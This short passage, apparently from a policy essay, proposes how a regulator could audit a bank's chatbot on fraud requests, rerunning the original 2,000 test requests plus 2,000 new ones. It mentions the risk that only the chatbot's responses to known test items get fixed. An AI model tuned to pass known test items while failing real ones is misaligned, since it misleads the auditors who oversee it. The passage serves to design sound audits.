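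A regulator could combine the useful parts of these cases. If the bank's chatbot failed its audit, the bank would have a month to report publicly to the regulator what it had changed. The auditor would then rerun the original 2,000 fraud requests, along with 2,000 new ones in case the bank had fixed only the chatbot's responses to the originals.
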